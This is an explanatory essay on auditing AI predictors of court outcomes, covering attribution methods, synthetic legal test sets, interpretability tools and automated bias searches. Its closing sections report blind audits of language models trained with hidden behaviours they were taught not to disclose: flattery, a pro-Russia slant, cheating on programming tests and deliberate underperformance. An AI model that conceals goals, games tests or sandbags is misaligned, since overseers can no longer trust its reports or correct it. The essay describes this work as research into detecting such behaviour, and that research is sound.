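The way the list was compiled gives good reason to doubt it. Software searched each judgment for references to numbered paragraphs of the facts, but a court may cite a paragraph only for a date, or rely on a fact without citing its number. The list also covers the case as a whole, while the predictor makes a separate prediction for each article. For example, paragraphs cited about a father's access to his daughter don't explain why nobody mentioned freedom of expression. A legal expert had marked the important facts in 50 cases, but the researchers considered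 that too few to use.

Even a perfect method could not have reached a correlation of 1, because the list only records whether the court cited a paragraph, while the attribution scores rank all of them. If the court cites one paragraph in ten, ranking those paragraphs at the top gives a Spearman correlation of about 0.52. The observed correlations are still far lower. Some of the gap could come from negative scores, which integrated gradients assigns to text that counts against an outcome. If the researchers ranked the scores with their signs, a paragraph that counted strongly against the outcome would be near the bottom, even if the court had discussed it at length.

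Comparing a model's choices with experts' choices would help only if the experts agreed. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Xu and colleagues that found low agreement on human rights cases, both between experts and models and among the experts. If two lawyers choose different paragraphs from the same case, a model can't match both, and a poor match with one of them is weak evidence of bad reasoning.

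Santosh and colleagues found higher agreement between experts in their study of Swiss appeals. Three legal experts marked the facts that supported or opposed each outcome, and their agreement on the German cases ranged from 0.61 to 0.93, depending on the pair and the measure. By one measure, both experts in a pair marked 64% to 82% of the words that either had marked. But the experts had read the whole judgment, including the court's reasons, because the researchers expected this to increase agreement. They were therefore partly agreeing about what the court had said. The scores also include the name of the lower court, which is easy to find. Agreement was weakest on facts that opposed the outcome.

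The Swiss researchers also removed one to four sentences at a time and measured the change in each predictor's confidence. Techniques that improved accuracy did not necessarily bring the predictors' reliance on the text closer to the experts' choices. Imperfect labels are less likely to explain this result because several predictors were compared against the same labels.

For the human rights predictor, I find the 87 correct answers out of 842 more convincing than the correlations or the erasures. Recognising that a prison case involves the ban on inhuman treatment may require little more than identifying the topic. Legal reasoning matters most in deciding whether a claim succeeds, and the predictor rarely recognised a claim that failed. Rejected claims made up only 6% of the labels, and the facts may omit the reasons for rejection, so the result does not prove that such a model could never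 learn to recognise them. But it supports the researchers' warning against using this model, regardless of what the explanation methods measured.

### When attribution cannot answer the question

Even with better labels, two models can have identical attribution scores and behave differently. Suppose two predictors use only a worker's number of absences. Each gives a worker with no absences an 80% chance of winning and gives Kowal, who has eleven, 60%. In the first, the chance drops at the third absence and then stays level. In the second, it drops at the eleventh. With zero absences as the reference, both integrated gradients and the Shapley value must give "absences" a score of −20 points in each predictor, because the scores have to add up to the difference between the two predictions and absences are the only input. But if Kowal had been absent only ten times, the second predictor would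 give her 80% and the first would still give her 60%.

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result. It covers every method that is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output, and linear, meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of Shapley methods, meet both conditions. For any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at telling a user how the model behaves. A rule such as "a high score means the model relies on this cue" could therefore flag models that don't rely on the cue at least as often as models that do.

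The theorem shows that attribution can mislead people, but not how often it does so for legal predictors. Researchers can measure how often by training a predictor on a known rule and checking its Shapley values against that rule. The theorem also has exceptions, such as linear models, where a change in a feature has the same effect everywhere. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly. For Kowal, that means a substitution test in which her claim is run with ten absences, then nine, then eight.

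Some researchers have given up properties that the theorem requires, so it does not apply to their scores. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that two usual requirements are too restrictive: completeness, and the rule that a feature with no effect on the model always gets zero. They keep linearity and build scores up from very simple models. In their main two-feature example, a feature's score is the average prediction when that feature keeps its actual value and the other takes every possible value. But one such average still does not show what would happen if Kowal had one absence fewer. The auditor would have to calculate the average again at ten absences and compare the two.

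In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) follow the recommendation to work directly on a precise question. Their method learns a ranking of a model's internal components, so that keeping the top few preserves the model's behaviour as well as possible while the rest take values from a different input. They point out that the theorem does not apply, because the method learns a ranking instead of scores that must add up, and because the user defines the goal. The ranking still identifies components that are enough to preserve the behaviour, and the full model may not depend on them, as with the suspect phrases in the Employment Tribunal study. An auditor using the method to study the judge's name would also have to supply pairs of cases that differ in the name, and so would need to suspect it already.

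## Can a nearly perfect predictor have learned the wrong rule?

Researchers don't know the exact rule that produced a set of court decisions, so it is hard to prove that a predictor trained on those decisions has learned the wrong rule. They can avoid this problem by inventing a rule, generating cases from it, and training a predictor on those cases alone.

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a benefit that pays pensioners' expenses for visiting a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant qualifies only by meeting all six conditions:

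1. The applicant is of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The applicant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The applicant is the patient's spouse.
4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
5. The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is within 50 miles if the patient is an in-patient, or beyond 50 miles if the patient is an out-patient.

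A program generated 2,400 applicants, half of whom qualified. Bench-Capon described each applicant with twelve facts relevant to qualifying and 52 irrelevant random numbers. He trained three small neural networks on these cases, and they correctly classified between 98.75% and 99.25% of 2,000 new applicants. The data contained no judge's name and no wording that could reveal the result.

He then took applicants who met the other five conditions and varied their age from 0 to 100. Two of the networks approved people of almost any age, including small children. The third took some account of age, but its threshold was far too low and differed by 15 years between men and women instead of five. All three networks ignored the distance condition.

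### Why four conditions are enough

The explanation is how the program generated the 1,200 rejected applicants. For each of the six conditions, it made 200 applicants fail that condition and filled in their other details at random, so most of them failed other conditions too. On average, they failed 4.1 conditions.

Suppose that a random applicant has a 50% chance of meeting any one condition. A network that checks only four conditions will reject all 800 applicants whom the program made to fail one of those four. Of the other 400, half fail the first of the four by chance, half of the rest fail the second, and so on, which leaves 25. In general, a network that checks k conditions wrongly approves

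200 × (6 − k) / 2ᵏ

applicants.

| Conditions checked | Wrongly approved | Accuracy on all 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 200 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 75 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 25 | 98.95% |

The 50% is a simplification. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2022), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and published the range of each variable. In their data, a random applicant has a 19% chance of having paid enough contributions and a 30% chance of having little enough capital. The chance of meeting all four conditions other than age and distance is about 1.4%. A network that ignored age and distance would wrongly approve about six applicants in 2,400, for an accuracy of 99.8%. So a score of 99% does not even show that a network has learned the other four conditions well.

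The same ranges show that a network could learn little about the two missing conditions from the training data. Among 2,400 applicants, we would expect only one or two to fail on age alone and about one to fail on distance alone, so learning either condition would correct almost no mistakes in training.

### The dedicated test set

Steging and colleagues turned Bench-Capon's check into a general method. To test whether a predictor has learned a particular condition, they use a dedicated test set in which every other condition is satisfied and only the facts that decide that condition vary. A predictor can do well on these cases only if it has learned the condition. They compare this to unit testing, in which programmers test one component of a program at a time.

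The age and gender set has 40,000 applicants, with 1,000 for each combination of sex and age in five-year steps, and 42.5% of them qualify. The distance set also has 40,000 applicants, half of whom qualify, and varies distance and patient type.

They also trained networks on a second kind of data, in which each rejected applicant fails exactly one condition. The table gives the average accuracy over 50 runs for networks with one hidden layer. "Ordinary" means data in which rejected applicants can fail several conditions.

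| Training data | Ordinary test | Fail-one test | Age and gender | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 2,400 fail-one | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 50,000 fail-one | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

The network in the first row got 98.97% of ordinary cases right but scored 52.14% on age and gender, less than the 57.5% it would have scored by rejecting everyone. If it approved everyone who was old enough, it rejected only about one in six of those who were too young. On distance, it did no better than approving every applicant would have.

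Of the two small training sets, the one made up of fail-one cases lowered ordinary accuracy by nearly three points but raised scores on the two dedicated sets by about 35. Anyone who chose between them by ordinary accuracy would therefore choose the worse rule. The mix of cases also mattered more than their number. A network trained on 2,400 fail-one cases did far better on both dedicated sets than one trained on 50,000 ordinary cases. With 50,000 fail-one cases, the networks placed the age thresholds correctly, at 60 and 65.

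The networks could therefore learn the rule, but ordinary data wasn't enough to teach it to them. Other kinds of learning program had similar trouble with the same benefit. Steging, Renooij and colleagues describe one called HeRo, which produces rules that people can read, in *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*. Its rules were highly accurate but left out the contributions condition. Another program learned almost the whole rule, but only after an expert had explained why it was wrong about six cases.

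Researchers disagree about which kind of data is more realistic. Bench-Capon suggested that real rejections would mostly involve one or two failed conditions, because people rarely claim a benefit they have no hope of getting. But he added that this assumes claimants understand the conditions. Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, call the ordinary data more realistic because the researcher controls less of it. If Bench-Capon is right, measuring accuracy on real claims would reveal much of the problem, since the first network's score fell to 72% on fail-one cases. A change in who applies is the greater danger. If the benefits office published a clear guide and people with no chance of qualifying stopped applying, a network that had scored 99% for years could start making many more mistakes.

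### Right features, wrong rule

Steging and colleagues also checked whether attribution methods would have exposed the faulty networks. They used SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which makes many small changes to one case, records the network's outputs, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the network near that case. They averaged the SHAP scores over 500 ordinary test cases, and 120 LIME explanations were consistent with those averages.

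SHAP revealed the problem in the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases. Gender and patient type were not among the 20 highest-scoring inputs, and distance scored about as high as the random numbers.

SHAP did not reveal the problem in the network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases. Patient type and distance now had high scores, and the random numbers had low ones. Gender still scored low, as one would expect even in a correct network, because it matters only between the ages of 60 and 64. Yet the network got only 60% of the age cases and 64% of the distance cases right.

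This can happen because the SHAP averages show how strongly each fact affects a network's output but not how the network combines the facts. Living close to the hospital should help the spouse of an in-patient and count against the spouse of an out-patient. Distance and patient status can both strongly affect the output even when the network combines them wrongly.

SHAP might have done better on the dedicated test cases, where a single condition decides the outcome. But an auditor who has built those cases can count the network's mistakes without SHAP. Even in the network where SHAP worked, only someone who knew that patient type and distance should matter would have recognized the low scores as wrong.

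A predictor can therefore use only permitted features and still apply the wrong rule to them. Suppose, to simplify the law, that workers dismissed without a meeting should win their cases, however often they were absent. A predictor uses only these two facts, but it has learned that a missing meeting helps only workers with fewer than ten absences. If few workers in the data have ten or more, the predictor will be right almost every time, but it will be wrong about Marta Kowal, who had eleven absences and was dismissed without a meeting.

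To find this mistake, the auditor would need to test the predictor on claims from workers with many absences whose employers held no meeting. Changing the judge's name or Kowal's surname would not reveal it, since the predictor uses neither. Attribution scores would not reveal it either, because they would show the predictor relying on absences and meetings, as it apparently should.

### Dutch tort law

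The hospital benefit is fictional, and Bench-Capon himself calls its sixth condition "somewhat peculiar". Steging and colleagues also tested two real articles of the Dutch Civil Code that govern when someone must pay for damage they have caused. Among other conditions, the act must be unlawful and imputable to the person. An act is imputable if it results from their fault or from something they must answer for under the law or common opinion. The researchers reduced the articles to ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 cases.

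Networks trained on 500 cases got 98% to 99% of ordinary test cases right. They scored 91% to 94% on the test set dedicated to imputability, but a network that always ordered payment would have scored 87.5%, because the act was imputable in that share of the cases.

Steging and colleagues report that the networks made no mistakes when the act was imputable, so all their errors must have involved acts that were not imputable. The accuracies imply that the networks wrongly ordered payment in 45% to 70% of those cases, depending on the number of layers. The paper gives a figure of 87.5% for the three-layer network, which can't be right if its accuracy was 91%. Even at the lower rates, the networks had learned the imputability condition badly.

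As with the benefit, the training data contained few cases from which the networks could have learned the imputability condition. Of the 912 possible cases with no duty to pay, only 16 fail on imputability alone, so a training set of 500 would contain about four of them. It would contain about 15 that fail on unlawfulness alone, and the networks learned that condition better. By the same calculation, they were wrong about 13% to 22% of lawful acts.

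### From artificial cases to legal text

In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied the method to the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights. Legal experts had divided this right into five issues that depend on 32 yes-or-no factors, and a violation requires all five issues. The researchers generated 5,000 cases from this structure and scored the networks on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

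The networks scored 99.5 on ordinary cases and 93.1 and 94.9 on the two most complicated issues. This gap is much smaller than in the benefit experiment, so a network with a high overall score has not always learned a badly wrong rule. Training on cases in which only one issue fails raised the two lower scores to 98.3 and 99.1 and slightly improved the ordinary score. This training helped most when there were few training cases, and it still helped when the researchers reversed up to about 30% of the facts in the training data.

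These cases are still rows of yes-or-no answers. Using real judgments would require experts to read each one and mark the 32 factors by hand. Other researchers have therefore written test cases as text.

*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) uses 8,000 altered cases based on short Chinese descriptions of crimes. Only some of the alterations should change the predicted article of the criminal law.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) uses ten "trap cases" to test whether chatbots follow a current rule or an outdated one. Indian judges used to have discretion over whether to grant specific performance, an order to carry out a contract. A 2018 amendment generally requires them to grant it, with some exceptions. A case is useful for this test only if the two rules lead to different results.

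A language model may also state a rule without applying it. When *LegalBench* (2023) tested earlier models, many of their explanations correctly restated the rule but did not mention the facts of the case. *LegalBench* therefore separately graded the reasoning from the facts to the conclusion.

Fixed test questions can end up in a model's training data. To reduce this risk, *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) uses a program that generates new puzzles about witnesses. In the simplest, Alice says that the train is late and Bob says that Alice is lying. The instructions are to believe witnesses unless there is testimony that they are lying, so the correct answer is not to believe Alice. If a third witness says that Bob is lying, Alice becomes believable again. In a chain like this, the first witness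 should be believed only if the number of witnesses is odd.

GPT-4o got 72% of the chains right. It solved nearly all the chains with two witnesses but did badly on longer ones with an even number of witnesses, because it tended to treat the first witness as truthful. In puzzles where several witnesses could accuse Alice directly, putting the statements in random order raised its accuracy from 52% to 75%, although the order makes no logical difference. The early reasoning model o1-preview solved all 75 chains it was given but got 22 of 262 harder puzzles wrong. These models date from 2024, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but the same program can generate longer puzzles for newer models.

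### What if nobody can write the rule down?

A dedicated test set needs a correct answer for every case, but much of the law is open-textured, meaning its terms do not settle how they apply to every situation. Kowal's tribunal has to decide whether her employer acted reasonably, and no list of conditions defines reasonableness. Bench-Capon and Visser, in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, call the problem pervasive and write that any system must address it unless it handles only entirely straightforward cases.

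The method can also look pointless when the rule is already known. Steging and colleagues concede that, in their fair-trial experiment, a program that applied the experts' rules directly would do better than the networks.

Bench-Capon anticipated part of this objection. He accepted that his benefit seems open-textured only to someone who doesn't know the six conditions, but reported that blurring the sharp limits gave broadly the same results. This is only a partial answer, because the person who blurs a limit still knows which facts count and roughly where the limit is, while lawyers in a dispute about reasonableness may disagree about both.

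A better reply is that an auditor can test one settled condition without writing down the whole rule. The deadline for Kowal's claim is a date, though "reasonable" may be vague. The auditor could collect claims that experts agree would succeed if filed on time, move the filing dates to years after the deadline with no excuse for the delay, and check whether the predicted chance of winning falls sharply. The experts would not have to define "reasonable". The test is therefore useful for an existing predictor whose developer never wrote down a rule, but passing it would not show how the predictor handles reasonableness.

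When conditions are less definite, experts may still agree on the direction of an effect. Because people often dispute which legal decisions are correct, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) looks for contradictions between a model's answers. It found clear inconsistencies in a model that predicts human rights violations, and in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when they predicted bail decisions from a defendant's criminal record. One check might require that adding a conviction never makes bail more likely. A model that fails has made a mistake somewhere, even if nobody knows the right decision in either case. Passing is much weaker evidence, because a model that ignored the criminal record would also pass.

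In some cases even the direction is unclear, and this may be intentional. Friedrich Waismann used "open texture" for the way words can become vague in extreme, hypothetical circumstances. Bix, in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, argues that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart was instead making mainly a policy argument, that courts should apply rules in a way that leaves judges some discretion. A test set that gave a single correct answer to every borderline case would remove that discretion, and a predictor that disagreed with it would not necessarily have learned the wrong rule. Auditors should therefore leave borderline cases out, even though they may make up much of what reaches a hearing, since the parties have more reason to settle when the outcome is clear.

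## How can an auditor find cues that nobody suspected?

Substitution tests, probes and dedicated test sets can check only for cues the auditor already suspects. Anyone auditing Marta Kowal's predictor would think to check her surname and the judge's name, but few would think to check whether it matters that she wrote her complaint to the employer by hand. Mentioning this might lower her predicted chance just as much.

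If a model adds up weights for phrases, experts can read the phrases with the largest weights and look for any they didn't expect. A neural network that processes whole pages or photographs has no such list. The auditor can instead look for patterns in its predictions, examine its internal workings, or use a second model to generate cues to test.

### Defendants' faces and bail

Within a day or two of an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a neural network to predict these decisions in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. The pixels of the defendant's mug shot alone explained between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable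 variation in the judges' decisions, depending on the measure.

The face-only model had an AUC of 0.625, against 0.5 for random guessing. Its forecasts are weak for any one person but separate groups quite well. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions and the quarter with the lowest. They differed by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes.

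A face shows age, sex and race, which any auditor would suspect as cues. These traits, skin colour, and ratings of how dominant, trustworthy, attractive and competent the person looked together explained 22.3% of the variation in the model's predictions. The researchers then had to name what explained the rest.

The researchers altered a mug shot to raise or lower the model's predicted chance of detention as far as possible while keeping the picture recognizable as a face. This gave them pairs of artificial faces that differed in little besides the features that changed the prediction, whereas two real photographs differ in many irrelevant ways. They showed the pairs to paid participants, who guessed which face the model scored higher and received feedback. The participants' accuracy began only slightly above chance and rose to nearly 70%. When asked to describe the difference, many said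 that one face was better groomed. Other participants then rated real mug shots for grooming, and the ratings correlated with the model's predictions.

The researchers repeated the procedure with pairs matched on grooming, and people named a second feature, a heavy or wide face. In the court records, the detention rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the best-groomed quarter of defendants than for the worst-groomed quarter, and 7 points lower for the quarter with the heaviest faces than for the quarter with the least heavy faces. Neither feature was familiar to staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society.

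Ludwig and Mullainathan had outsiders name the two cues because researchers might see what they expected in the pictures. That makes the names credible as descriptions of what the model used. The claim that grooming influences judges has less support. In a laboratory experiment, laypeople playing the judge were more likely to detain a defendant whose photograph the researchers had altered to look less groomed, but no real judges took part. A predictor that also had the charge and the criminal record might rely less on the face than a model given only the face.

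The method finds only features that people can put into words, and the two features people named left much of the model's behaviour unexplained. It also finds only cues in the data researchers give it, so somebody first had to think of including the photographs.

Ludwig and Mullainathan also suggest applying the method to court transcripts. For Kowal's predictor, a language model could rewrite summaries of claims, making as few changes as possible to raise or lower the predicted chance of winning. Readers who know nothing about the predictor would then describe how the versions differ. An auditor would have to check that the rewriting had not changed any fact that should matter.

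### Sparse autoencoders

Looking inside a network seems more direct, but for years the parts appeared unreadable. A neuron, the network's basic unit, outputs a single number. Researchers at Anthropic (2023) looked for another unit because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the predictor's internal list of numbers as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers call each entry a feature and hope that it stands for a single concept. If h is the original list and z the list of features, then

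z = max(0, E h + e)

ĥ = D z + d

where ĥ is a copy of h rebuilt from the features, and training sets the numbers in E, e, D and d to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ zᵢ

The first term is large when the copy is poor, the second when many features are active, and λ sets the balance between them. Training needs no labels, so the autoencoder can learn concepts that nobody suspected.

An auditor would then proceed as follows:

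1. Run many claims through the predictor and record the value of every feature.
2. Take out one feature's contribution, so that h becomes h − zᵢDᵢ (Dᵢ is the column of D for that feature). Let the predictor finish its calculation, and note how far the prediction moves. Rank the features by their average effect.
3. Name the top features by reading the passages where each has its highest values, and check the names on new passages.
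4. Ask a lawyer which of the named features a judge could properly consider.
5. Switch off the rest together and count how many predictions change.

With thousands of features, step 2 is slow, so auditors can estimate the effects from gradients and confirm only the largest by removal.

Suppose that removing one feature lowers Kowal's predicted chance from 60% to 48%, and that this feature is active in passages about dismissal without a meeting. Dismissal without a meeting is a lawful basis for the prediction. Removing a second feature raises the chance from 60% to 68%, and this feature is active wherever a summary mentions a handwritten document. The auditor has now found a possibly impermissible cue that nobody had suspected, and can test it by substitution.

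*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced this way of repairing a classifier. A person reads the features that the classifier depends on and switches off those irrelevant to the task. The classifier then does better on data unlike its training data. However, the autoencoder's copy is never perfect. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applied the same analysis to a classifier of short biographies and found that part of what affected the output was in the difference between h and ĥ. An auditor could miss a cue there, because that difference has no features to read.

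Clinical notes are a more realistic test. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used autoencoders with about 16,000 features on two small versions of Google's open model Gemma 2. They looked for the features that best predicted whether a hospital patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race, yet the best single feature had an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. The feature was active on "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine use, imprisonment and gunshot wounds.

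An existing public label described one feature as references to vehicle maintenance, but in the hospital notes that feature was active on heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had a language model write new labels from clinical text. An auditor of a tribunal predictor would similarly need labels written from tribunal judgments.

To test whether the race feature affected decisions, the researchers increased its value while each model read 500 hospital summaries and answered whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Increasing a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. The researchers chose the size of the increase partly by how many "yes" answers it produced, so the 51- and 80-point rises show how much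 the race feature can change answers when amplified, but are only weak evidence of how much race matters for an ordinary note.

When asked to invent patients with cocaine problems, the smaller model made 88% of them Black. The share fell to 64% when the researchers told the model to avoid stereotypes, and to 46% when they switched the feature off. Switching it off worked less well on real notes.

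Ahsan and Wallace chose race in advance, so only its link to cocaine and prison was unsuspected. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) also chose their targets in advance, starting with seven known biases of language models that grade answers. Ranking features by their effect on the outcome, as in step 2, would avoid that choice, but someone would still have to read and name the top-ranked features.

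### Reading single neurons

In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up too soon on interpreting individual neurons. If they are right, an auditor could rank and interpret the predictor's own neurons without using a second network or leaving a remainder that can't be interpreted.

In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's output. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A project that Cammarata started in 2023 had counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. The 90% estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as a single job.

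The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested whether written descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour. Given a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which is easy to rule out, and an auditor needs descriptions precise enough to distinguish a handwritten complaint from a typed one.

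An auditor who names a neuron only from the passages that activate it may miss how it affects the prediction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer, but an automated description of when it fires did not mention John.

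In the same work, making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, although most of them represented related concepts. A cue such as the judge's identity could also be spread across many neurons, so switching off one may change little.

Even if an auditor can read each neuron, a prediction may depend on too many of them to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep per token (a word or part of a word) for their predictions to get only slightly worse. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. These counts cover everything the model does with the text. Far fewer neurons may affect the prediction of one legal outcome, but nobody can read 286,000 descriptions per token to find out. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability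 team has shifted away from decomposing whole models and towards more immediate safety problems, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

Many legal predictors began as general language models that a developer trained further on cases, so an auditor can shorten the list by comparing the predictor with the original model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original, and reports that this helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in the later model. For Kowal's predictor, the neurons that changed most during training on judgments would be a sensible place to start.

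### One model searching for another's biases

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated every step from suggesting cues to testing them. Their program groups a task's inputs into ten clusters and shows a language model three inputs from each. The model suggests concepts that might affect decisions and writes instructions for adding or removing each one. Another model discards concepts whose edits also change something else, which removed 42% of them. The program then runs pairs of edited inputs through the target model, starting with small samples and moving to larger ones, and drops concepts that look unlikely to show an effect.

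The statistical test counts only pairs in which the decision changes. Let b be the number of pairs in which adding the concept turns a rejection into an acceptance, and c the number in which it does the opposite:

test statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose that mentioning a handwritten complaint turns 60 predicted wins in 1,000 claims into losses and 30 losses into wins. The test statistic is 10, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 0.16% of the time. This would be convincing if the auditor had tested only one concept. But anyone who tests 40 concepts at the usual 5% threshold should expect about two false alarms, so the program divides the threshold by the number of concepts. For 40 concepts the threshold is 0.125%, which the handwriting effect does not meet. Testing more concepts covers more possible cues but makes each one harder to confirm, unless the auditor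 has more claims to test.

The researchers tested the program on seven models and three tasks: choosing whom to interview for a job, approving loans and admitting students. It found preferences for women and minority applicants, which earlier researchers had found by hand, and other preferences that they had not looked for. Formal writing raised loan approvals by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points in two Gemma models, and signs of good English raised them by 2.1 to 4.8 points in three models. One model preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages.

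These finds are useful, but a thoughtful person could have suggested all of them. The language model that proposes concepts is given only the inputs, not the target's decisions, so it suggests whatever seems plausible from the text. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from the target's behaviour instead. Its target is a reward model, which developers use to score answers when training other models. From 50 pairs of answers that the target had scored, it derived six possible biases, including biases towards needless elaboration and towards putting numbers on uncertainty.

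An auditor of a court predictor would have to change the program of Arcuschin and colleagues in two ways. The program looks for biases missing from the target's written reasoning, so it drops any concept cited openly in more than 30% of the relevant answers. The auditor should keep those concepts, because a judge may not rely on a claimant's religion whether or not anyone mentions it. The auditor would also have to change the program's test, which requires more changes in one direction than in the other. That test would miss a judge's name that helps some claimants and hurts equally many others, as in the invented substitution test with four flips and a mean shift of zero.

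The researchers also planted biases by instructing a model to favour or disfavour applicants with a certain attribute. In 40 of the tests, they told the model to keep this out of its reasoning, and the program detected 34 of these secret biases (85%). All six misses occurred because the program wrongly classified the bias as mentioned by the model, rather than because it failed to propose the attribute. This suggests that the attribute was already on its list. If so, the 85% measures how well the program tests listed attributes, and its chance of finding an unsuspected cue is lower.

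When language models investigate, they also tend to test examples that fit their current guess, which rarely shows that the guess is wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) found this tendency in eleven models using a classic puzzle, in which the player works out a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing examples. Instructing the models to look for counterexamples raised their success rate from 42% to 56%.

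### Blind audits

A fairer measure of discovery is a blind audit, in which one team plants a flaw and another has to find it without being told what it is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of an open language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. The auditors were AI agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Each agent could chat with its target and use at most one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

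| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Target continues many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Target writes what a user might say | 53.2% |
| Target continues replies that a helper model began | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool found fewer than three in five of the planted behaviours, even with ten guesses. The average success rate across all tools ranged from 51% for the easiest kind of training to 22% for the hardest. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped with particular models. For example, they raised the success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 for a model whose planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation.

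Agents often failed to use the evidence they had. When they audited a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder pointed to features about the input and output formats of competition problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools gave them false leads, which they followed. Better investigators may make more use of the evidence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026) trained a model to describe another model's internal activity in plain sentences, and agents with these descriptions outperformed others at auditing a deliberately misaligned model.

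People have also done such audits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one in which three of four teams found a hidden objective. In another they cite, auditors could not tell from inputs and outputs alone which models were deliberately underperforming.

The three best tools in the table only work on a model that writes text. A predictor that outputs only "60%" for Kowal cannot continue a sentence or imitate a user. Its auditor would have to edit claims and examine the model's internals, and the tools for examining internals did worse in these tests. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than cues a model picked up from thousands of judgments, because the extra training that implants them changes a small and fairly readable part of the model.

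Only the bail study's model predicted court decisions. The models in the other studies handled hospital notes, job and loan applications, student admissions, biographies, the grading of answers or general conversation. The studies' success rates are therefore at best a rough guide to what an auditor would achieve with a tribunal predictor.

### Why a failed search is weak evidence

Suppose the auditor thinks there is a probability p that Kowal's predictor relies on some unsuspected cue, and her method would find such a cue with probability s. If the search finds nothing, and the method never raises false alarms, the probability becomes

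p × (1 − s) / [p × (1 − s) + (1 − p)]

If the probability starts at 50%, a failed search with the best tool in the table (s = 0.58) lowers it to about 30%. At the 22% success rate for the hardest models, a failed search lowers it only to 44%.

Repeating the search helps less than the 58% average suggests, and less than trying a different method. That average could mean that every flaw has a 58% chance of being found in each run, or that the method always finds some flaws and never finds others. The audits look more like the second case. Agents that could only chat found one model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but rarely found another model's habit of praising everything that Anthropic's researchers showed it. With the tool that makes the target write a user's message, they found that habit in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

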